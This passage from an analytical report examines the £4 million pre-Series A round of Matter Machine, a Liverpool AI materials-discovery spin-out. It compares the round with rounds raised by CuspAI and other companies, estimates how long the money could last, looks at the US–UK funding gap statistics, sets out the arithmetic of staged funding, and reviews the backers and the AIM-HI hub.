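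The three markets that IP Group's chief executive named would suit such deals to different degrees. Batteries match the research group's best-known discovery, but battery makers need large quantities at low prices, and a new material would have to compete with established sulphides. Catalysts could be more attractive commercially, because a chemical plant may pay a high price per kilogram for one that increases its output. However, a catalyst business would have less published evidence behind it, because the research group's best-documented recent discoveries are lithium conductors and oxides with unusual structures. The third market, "advanced manufacturing", is too broad to identify a customer or a product.

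Rosseinsky told Dumé that the lessons from Li₇Si₂S₇I about fast-moving ions could also apply to fuel cells, electrolysers that make hydrogen, and sodium and magnesium batteries. Each would need a different conductor, because Li₇Si₂S₇I carries lithium. A company that sells searches could therefore win several contracts from one scientific idea, but each new material would need its own tests and scale-up.

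## Is £4 million enough, and what do the backers add?

Four million pounds should pay a small team to search for new materials for about two years, but it won't bring one to market. Matter Machine will need more investment, or income from partners, fairly soon. Its two main investors can afford to invest again, and Gordon Sanghera has raised far larger sums before, although for a company that sells machines rather than materials.

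### How the round compares with others

The most prominent rival round is CuspAI's. Dina reports that the Cambridge company raised $450 million in July 2026 at a $2.6 billion valuation, from investors led by the American firms Kleiner Perkins and NEA. Kakar, in *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*, puts the same round at £330 million, more than 80 times what Matter Machine raised.

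CuspAI's first round, a $30 million seed round in 2024, is a fairer comparison than its Series B. A Series B is normally the second large venture capital round, and a company raising one has usually had years to show what it can do. CuspAI's seed round was about six times the size of Matter Machine's round.

The table converts dollars at the rate implied by CuspAI's two figures, about $1.36 to the pound. The two American companies' figures are from autumn 2025, and either company may have raised more since.

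| Company | Date | Stage | Amount | Approximate value in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lila Sciences (US) | September and October 2025 | Series A | $350 million | £257 million |
| Periodic Labs (US) | September 2025 | Seed | $300 million | £220 million |
| CuspAI (UK) | July 2026 | Series B | $450 million | £330 million |
| Polaron (UK) | 2026 | Seed | $8 million | £6 million |
| Matter Machine (UK) | October 2026 | Pre-Series A | £4 million | £4 million |
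| Apoello (UK) | February 2026 | Pre-seed | £470,000 | £470,000 |

These companies also do different things. Lila Sciences works on drugs as well as materials, and Polaron sells software that helps customers improve materials they already make. Apoello focuses on organic electronics, and more than two-thirds of its money came from the investment firm SFC Capital and the state-owned British Business Bank, according to the University of Liverpool.

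A funding round's name is a weak guide to its size. Concretene, a Manchester company that makes graphene for concrete, raised £4.5 million in the first part of its Series A (Ingham, 2026, *Manchester graphene spin-out Concretene raises £4.5m in Series A*), barely more than Matter Machine's "pre-Series A". Periodic Labs raised 50 times Concretene's amount in a seed round. Hickson (2026), in *Deepening University-Investor Links*, a review for Britain's public research funder, UKRI, points out that one investor's seed round can be another's Series A, especially when one backs software and the other new science.

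Matter Machine's £4 million is a good result by the standards of ordinary spin-outs, which are a better comparison than famous ones. In Hickson's figures for deals between 2019 and 2024, the average pre-seed or seed deal was £2.2 million or less in every part of the UK, and the median Series A or B deal was £3.9 million or less. The average Series A or B deal was as high as £13.2 million in one region because a few companies raised very large sums.

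### How long the money could last

Matter Machine has not published a budget, so any estimate depends on assumptions. As an illustration, suppose that it employs 15 people at £100,000 each a year, including pensions and employment taxes, and spends another £500,000 a year on laboratory costs. The money would last

$$\frac{4{,}000{,}000}{15 \times 100{,}000 + 500{,}000} = 2 \text{ years}$$

How long the £4 million lasts depends on hiring. With 25 people, it would last 16 months. If the company started with five people and grew steadily to 15 over the first year, it would last about two years and three months. If partners paid £500,000 a year for research and their projects needed no extra staff, the original estimate of two years would rise to two years and eight months.

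A team of 15 is plausible for a company of this size. Polaron, which raised somewhat more, had nine people at its round and expected to have about 18 within a year, according to Mundell. But Polaron sells software, whereas Matter Machine needs furnaces, X-ray time and pure ingredients, so £500,000 for the laboratory could be too little.

If raising the next round takes six months and the directors want another six months' money in reserve, two years of funding gives the company only one year to produce results that persuade new investors. The Liverpool group's oxide workflow takes eight days per batch, so the company could run about 45 consecutive batches in that year. That is probably enough for several searches, but it leaves little time for a customer to test any materials found.

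CuspAI's round would last 165 years at £2 million a year, but CuspAI evidently plans to spend it much faster. The two companies are making different bets about how much money it takes to find a valuable material.

### Would an American company have raised more?

Sanghera thinks £4 million is enough. He told Business Matters that if the company were American, it would have "raised £20m to £30m in one hit". Ingham (2026), in *Liverpool AI materials spin-out Matter Machine raises £4m*, adds that American start-ups have access to almost four times as much private funding as British ones, and nine times as much for investments above £100 million.

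Those numbers reflect the market of five years ago. Ingham took them from her own September article, *Golden Triangle takes two-thirds of UK spinout venture capital*, which credits the Council for Science and Technology, a body that advises the prime minister. Hickson uses them too, and his footnote leads to a letter that the council's co-chairs sent in September 2021. That letter, Vallance and Browne's *Letter to the Prime Minister on investment in innovative science and technology companies* (2021), gives the start-up figure as 3.6 times.

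Vallance and Browne also don't say whether they adjusted for the size of the two countries. The US has about five times Britain's population and an economy more than seven times as large. If 3.6 is a ratio of unadjusted totals, British start-ups received more funding relative to the size of the economy than American ones did, and the statistic undermines Sanghera's point.

Other measures give quite different gaps. The British Business Bank puts American funding for late-stage companies at 1.4 times the British level, according to *Written evidence from British Private Equity and Venture Capital Association*, a submission to Parliament from the investors' trade body, the BVCA. Hickson quotes the bank's figures by industry. Relative to GDP, Britain invests twice as much as the US in financial technology. In research-heavy industries, apparently on the same basis, British companies raise 41%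 less, so the American figure is about 1.7 times the British one. That ratio is probably the most relevant to Matter Machine, and it is far smaller than the fivefold gap between £4 million and £20 million.

The size of the round matters more than these averages. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST advice on scale-up finance for innovative science and technology companies* (2024) finds Britain close behind Silicon Valley in rounds of up to $15 million, but "significantly behind" in rounds of $15 million to $100 million. Matter Machine's £4 million (about $5.5 million) is well within the first range, while the £20 million to £30 million that Sanghera had in mind ($27 million to $41 million) is in the second. This supports his remark, although Silicon Valley is the strongest part of the American market and not typical of it.

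The same qualification applies to universities. Ulrichsen (2026), in *Investing in Success*, the data study behind Hickson's review, finds that spin-outs from leading universities around Boston, San Francisco and New York are much more likely than British spin-outs to get very large deals at every stage. British spin-outs compare well with those from a wider group of major American research universities. A Liverpool company like Matter Machine might therefore find it no easier to raise £30 million if it were in Ohio.

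Location within Britain makes a large difference as well. Among spin-outs founded between 2013 and 2024, Hickson reports that those from Oxford, Cambridge and London made up 45% of the companies and raised 67% of the venture capital. The average amount per company, compared with the rest of the country, is therefore

$$\frac{67/45}{33/55} \approx 2.5 \text{ times as much}$$

Some of that reflects a few very large rounds and a different mix of industries. Universities elsewhere also told Hickson that new-science companies often fail to complete a round because no specialist investor will lead it. Matter Machine avoided that problem when IP Group agreed to lead its round.

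Machenta and CuspAI show that British companies can raise the kind of sum Sanghera described, though such rounds are rare. Two weeks after Matter Machine's announcement, Tech.eu published *London robotics startup Machenta raises $40M seed investment* (2026). That is about £29 million, near the top of his range. Carrillo (2026), in *Imperial robotics AI spinout Machenta breaks seed funding record raising £40 million*, gives the same number in pounds, so one of the two reports probably has the wrong currency. Carrillo names the investors as the Swedish firm Creandum and the American firm Union Square Ventures, and calls the round the largest seed investment in any British robotics start-up.

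Money was not generally scarce in 2026 either. Venture capital for spin-outs had fallen to £1.3 billion in 2025, the lowest since 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *UK university spin-out activity ‘growing beyond golden triangle’* (2026). But Lane (2026), in *The UK mustn’t stifle overseas investment in bioscience spin-outs*, cites a November estimate from the data company Dealroom that British spin-outs were on course to raise a record £4.3 billion in 2026. Different organisations compiled the two figures, so the rise may be less steep than it appears. Matter Machine's smaller round may owe as much to its youth and its undecided market as to British investors.

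### One large round or several small ones

Sanghera said the company would "breadcrumb" its funding instead, and that this was "not a bad thing". There is a good case for this, because a company that waits until it has results can sell its shares at a higher price.

Suppose, for illustration, that investors think a company is worth £8 million today and that it will eventually need £24 million. If it raises all the money now, it will be worth £32 million including the cash, and the existing owners will keep a quarter of it. If it raises only £4 million now, they keep 8/12, or two-thirds. Suppose that a discovery then raises the company's value to £40 million before it takes the other £20 million. The original owners end up with

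$$\frac{8}{12} \times \frac{40}{60} \approx 44\%$$

The benefit depends entirely on the company's value rising. If it were still worth £12 million at the second round, the original owners would have a quarter, the same as if they had raised everything at once. If its value had fallen to £6 million, they would have about 15%. An optimistic American investor might also pay a much higher price at the start, which would remove most of the reason to wait.

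Investors gain from funding companies in stages because most young companies fail. Hickson cites an estimate that 70% of venture-backed European start-ups fail. An investor who gave ten companies £24 million each would spend £240 million. Giving each £4 million first, and another £20 million only to the three that survived, would cost £100 million. Materials discovery suits this approach fairly well because finding out whether a crystal exists and has a useful property costs much less than building a plant to make it.

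Hickson's evidence against small steps is mostly about rounds that are too small. Some spin-outs outside the main centres rely on "drip feed" funding, in which repeated small investments take up the managers' time, hurt the valuation and slow the work. His example is Antiverse, an antibody-design company in Cardiff that has had a series of small grants and investments since 2017. Companies backed by Oxford Science Enterprises, a fund with £850 million, get larger rounds and reach each of Series A, B and C about a year sooner than typical spin-outs outside Oxford, Cambridge and London. The money may be part of the reason, but the fund also chooses from Oxford's research and may pick companies that would have grown quickly anyway.

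Vallance and Browne compare Oxbotica, an Oxford spin-out that writes software for self-driving vehicles, with its American rival Aurora. Oxbotica raised £7.7 million in 2018 and £12.5 million in 2019, with IP Group leading both rounds. Aurora raised $90 million in 2018 and $530 million in early 2019. By 2021 Aurora had raised about ten times as much as Oxbotica in total and was preparing to go public at a valuation of $11 billion. However, Aurora's founders had held senior posts in the self-driving projects of Google, Tesla and Uber, so investors had reasons other than geography to pay more. A high valuation before a company has much revenue also does not prove that it spent the money well.

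Several large specialist funds told Hickson that there is no shortage of money for the most promising companies and that investors have become choosier. These funds have an interest in believing this, because it suggests they were right to turn companies down. Their view also depends on investors hearing about every good company, which Hickson doubts.

Matter Machine's £4 million is more than a small instalment, but its next round could be harder to raise. Ulrichsen found that pre-seed and seed investment in British spin-outs nearly doubled between 2019 and 2024, from £100 million to £195 million, while investment at Series A and B fell from £594 million in 2020 to £456 million in 2024. Of the spin-outs at least three years old, 44% had raised more than £2 million, as Matter Machine has done in one round, but Ulrichsen reports a sharp drop between that level and £10 million.

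### What Sanghera brings from Oxford Nanopore

Oxford Nanopore makes devices that read DNA by passing a strand through a tiny hole and measuring changes in an electric current. Under Sanghera, the company started in 2005, took nine years to get a device to its first outside researchers, and took another seven to reach its £3.4 billion flotation. Very few British spin-outs have got that far, so he has a strong record of building a company from university science and keeping investors on board for 16 years.

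The record since the flotation is weaker. In 2024 the company lost £146 million on revenue of £183 million. Its shares, floated at 425 pence, traded far below that price throughout 2024 and 2025. Investors who bought at the flotation and kept their shares did badly, even though the technology worked and had thousands of users. Ingham reported that Sanghera had stepped down as chief executive but gave no reason.

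His most useful experience for Matter Machine is probably raising money repeatedly for a company with little to sell. He has also had to turn a delicate laboratory effect into a product that works reliably for customers, and any new electrolyte or catalyst would pose the same challenge. He knows how to recruit scientists and when to stop improving a product and ship it. He also has a working relationship with IP Group, which backed Oxford Nanopore too.

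Oxford Nanopore's sales model applies less well to materials. The company sells its devices to laboratories, which then keep buying the disposable parts that contain the pores. A single researcher can try a device cheaply and publish the results, and thousands of small customers can add up to a business. A battery maker, however, needs years of testing before it can adopt a new electrolyte, and it may be the only customer for a long time. If that customer left, the materials company could lose most of its income.

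Oxford Nanopore also controlled its whole product, from the pore to the software. Matter Machine's crystals would be one ingredient in a partner's product, so the company would depend on the partner's timetable and have less influence over the price. Rosseinsky's academic collaborations with industry may help, but the company would still benefit from a senior person who has sold materials to manufacturers. Nobody named in the announcement has that as their main background.

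### IP Group and Northern Gritstone

IP Group began with a 2001 deal to fund Oxford's chemistry department in return for a share in its spin-outs. Hickson reports that it has since invested over $2.3 billion in more than 500 companies. That averages about $4.6 million per company, less than Matter Machine's round, although a few companies receive far more than the rest. IP Group can afford to invest again, but the average suggests that most of its companies have had to raise most of their money elsewhere.

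IP Group also led other rounds of this type in 2026. Mach42 (2026), which develops AI software for checking chip designs, announced in July that IP Group had led its £7 million round, with money from BGF and Foresight Group. Other young AI companies are therefore competing for IP Group's attention and further funding.

IP Group has a financial interest in Matter Machine, both directly and through its subsidiary Parkwalk. As a listed company, it reports the value of its holdings to its shareholders, so a later round at a higher price would usually let it report a gain before Matter Machine had earned anything. That is a reason for caution about its praise for the company and for Sanghera, though an investor that puts in money on the same terms as others also loses it if the company fails.

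Northern Gritstone is much younger. According to Ingham, it launched in May 2022 and had invested in 51 companies by April 2026, when a further £20 million took its capital to £382 million. Its £1.1 million investment in Matter Machine is about 0.3% of that, so it has plenty left for later rounds. It describes this capital as permanent, whereas a typical venture capital fund has to sell its holdings and return the money after about ten years. Permanent capital suits materials well, because a crystal found in year three might not reach the market until year 15.

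Four years is too short to judge Northern Gritstone's investments, but Ulrichsen suggests that funds like it may be one reason universities outside the traditional centres, including Liverpool, now produce more spin-outs. Ulrichsen also found that companies with both a university and a university-linked fund among their first investors tended to raise significantly more venture capital later. Matter Machine has both. But such funds may be good at spotting companies that would have done well without them, and Ulrichsen calls for much more detailed work on what the funds contribute.

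All six backers in the announcement are financial or regional investors. None is a manufacturer that would use a new material, so none can replace a customer. CuspAI's partners, by comparison, include Samsung, Hyundai and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. An investment from a battery or chemicals company would give Matter Machine a place to test its materials and some evidence of demand.

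Larger rounds will probably also require foreign money. Ulrichsen found that British investors can often fund spin-out deals below £2 million on their own, but many larger deals include overseas investors. More than half of the deals worth £100 million or more had no investor headquartered in Britain. Norrsken Evolve, from Sweden, is the only overseas investor Matter Machine has listed so far.

### Public money and the AI Materials Hub for Innovation

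The AI Materials Hub for Innovation, or AIM-HI, has much more funding than Matter Machine, but none of that money is an investment in Matter Machine. Bionow's *University of Liverpool awarded over £23M to turbocharge regional economic growth* reports a £15 million award to the hub from a UKRI fund for local partnerships, along with more than £30 million from the private sector. The £23 million in the headline also covers a separate project on biofilms, the layers of microbes that form on surfaces.

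The award pays for only part of the hub's £100 million cost. If the award and the private contributions both count towards that total, up to £55 million is still to come. According to the University of Liverpool's *University unveils plans to establish UK’s flagship AI-driven materials discovery centre*, the hub will form part of a £111 million building project for chemistry. On the illustrative budget above, Matter Machine's £4 million would run out about three years before the building is due to open in 2031.

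Some of the hub's services could start earlier and help a small company. Bionow lists shared AI tools, training in AI for materials chemistry, and programmes to help start-ups grow. The hub also aims to address a shortage of laboratory robots that companies can buy, which might eventually save Matter Machine from building its own. Local competitors could use the same services. IP Group said only that Matter Machine "contributes to" the hub, not whether it receives anything in return.

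Public money does reach Matter Machine indirectly, through its investors. The British Business Bank was the main backer of the £20 million Northern Gritstone raised in April, and LYVA Labs and the Parkwalk fund also benefit from public money or tax relief. This support makes the round partly a product of government policy and gives some backers a reason to value jobs in the north of England as well as profit. That could make them more patient than ordinary investors, but also reluctant to see the company move closer to customers or investors abroad.
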